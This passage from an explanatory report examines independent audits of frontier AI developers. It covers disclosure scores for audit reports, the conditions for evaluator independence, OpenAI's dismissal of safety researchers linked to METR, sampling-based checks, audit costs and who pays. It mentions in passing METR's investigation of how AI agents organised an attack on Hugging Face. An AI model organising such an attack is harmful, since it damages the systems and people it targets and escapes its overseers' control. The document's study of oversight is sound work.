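| What | Scope, purpose and when the findings expire | 1.25 | The agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| How | The method and how to interpret the results | 1.15 | Examined transcripts, 7% of them spoofed |
| Access | What the auditors could see, and their time and resources | 0.35 | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
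| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 | OpenAI asked for the work; METR did it unpaid |
| Review | Who checked the report and how to correct it | 1.10 | States that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week in July, while OpenAI's own report covered the events before and after. An evaluator can therefore rely on METR's investigation for how the agents organised the attack, but depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for the earlier warning signs.

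Only three of the 20 reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample contained any information on integrity, and that information was mainly about the people hired for comparison with the AI, not the auditors. The reports by METR and the UK's AI institute scored zero on integrity. No report stated when its findings would expire, although a model can change within weeks.

Earlier guidance did little to encourage better reports. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight covered disclosing how an audit keeps its integrity, and only two covered auditors' access and resources. Neither of those two was among the six company policies. Guidance has since begun to improve. AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

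Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a weak evaluation could score well if it was described frankly. They also admit that completing the card would take time from busy auditors, and that someone could fill it in falsely.

### What makes an evaluator independent?

Independence takes more than not owning shares in the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) sets three conditions. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power, data or access. They must have the means to run and repeat the tests. They must also be able to keep evaluating over time, for example when the next model comes out.

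METR only partly met these conditions at OpenAI. Its investigators formed and published their own conclusions, but they worked on OpenAI's premises within limits OpenAI set, and they would need its permission to return. METR acknowledges that companies it has assessed also give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses in its evaluations.

Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes, not audits of companies. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The same problem could easily arise at a frontier developer, where an auditor may be free to choose the questions but needs the company's systems to answer them.

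An evaluator also needs people inside the company who can speak openly. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

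OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies, and didn't link the dismissals to METR. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three also wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who don't know what they're allowed to tell an auditor may now say less. A written agreement on what staff may share would protect both sides.

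### Why reports and audits need each other

An auditor can test a claim only if it is specific enough to be proved false. Google DeepMind says a safety case "may be updated", so an auditor would find that the company had complied whether or not it had updated anything. Anthropic's promise of a yearly outside review is much easier to test. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would first have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

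Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of policy. A developer with a vague policy could therefore pass its audit every year. Standard questions would give auditors the same definite claims to test at every company.

Standard questions reveal little without audits, because a board that sees one slide a year on AI risk can truthfully report that it reviewed the risk. If an auditor may read the minutes, directors have to expect questions about what they discussed.

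The auditor can check a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. Suppose a company gives 40 factual answers and four are false. An auditor who picks five at random has about a 43% chance of including at least one false answer, and one who picks ten has about a 70% chance. The company doesn't know which answers the auditor will pick, so it has a reason to get all 40 right. This works only if the answers are specific, because vague answers would take longer to check and checking them would reveal less.

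### Cost, scarce auditors and who pays

A level 1 audit would cost a developer at California's $500 million threshold 0.06% to 0.12% of its annual revenue. That is affordable, but a developer that pays for audits while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, which is one argument for requiring all developers to have them. The same audit would make no sense for a retailer with one chatbot, and Brundage and colleagues don't propose it for companies that only use AI. Those companies could, for a small fraction of the price, have someone check a few answers, such as whether a committee met on the stated date.

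Finding the auditors is harder. They need to understand AI, security and governance, and many people with that expertise own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, let specialists with declared interests do limited parts of the work, and train academic researchers to take part. They also warn that requiring more audits than the available experts can do well would encourage auditors to cut corners. Illinois has allowed some time to build up a supply of auditors, but it isn't clear that there will be enough good ones by 2028.

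An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit. Brundage and colleagues want payment that never depends on the audit's result, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and a public body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They would also prefer that someone other than the audited company pay, but haven't settled on who.

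Stopping clients from paying their auditors wouldn't be enough either. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment, and in its earlier report on the four companies it had still made allowances to preserve good relations with them. METR depends on those companies for access, which they can refuse next time unless a law or contract gives the auditor a right to return.
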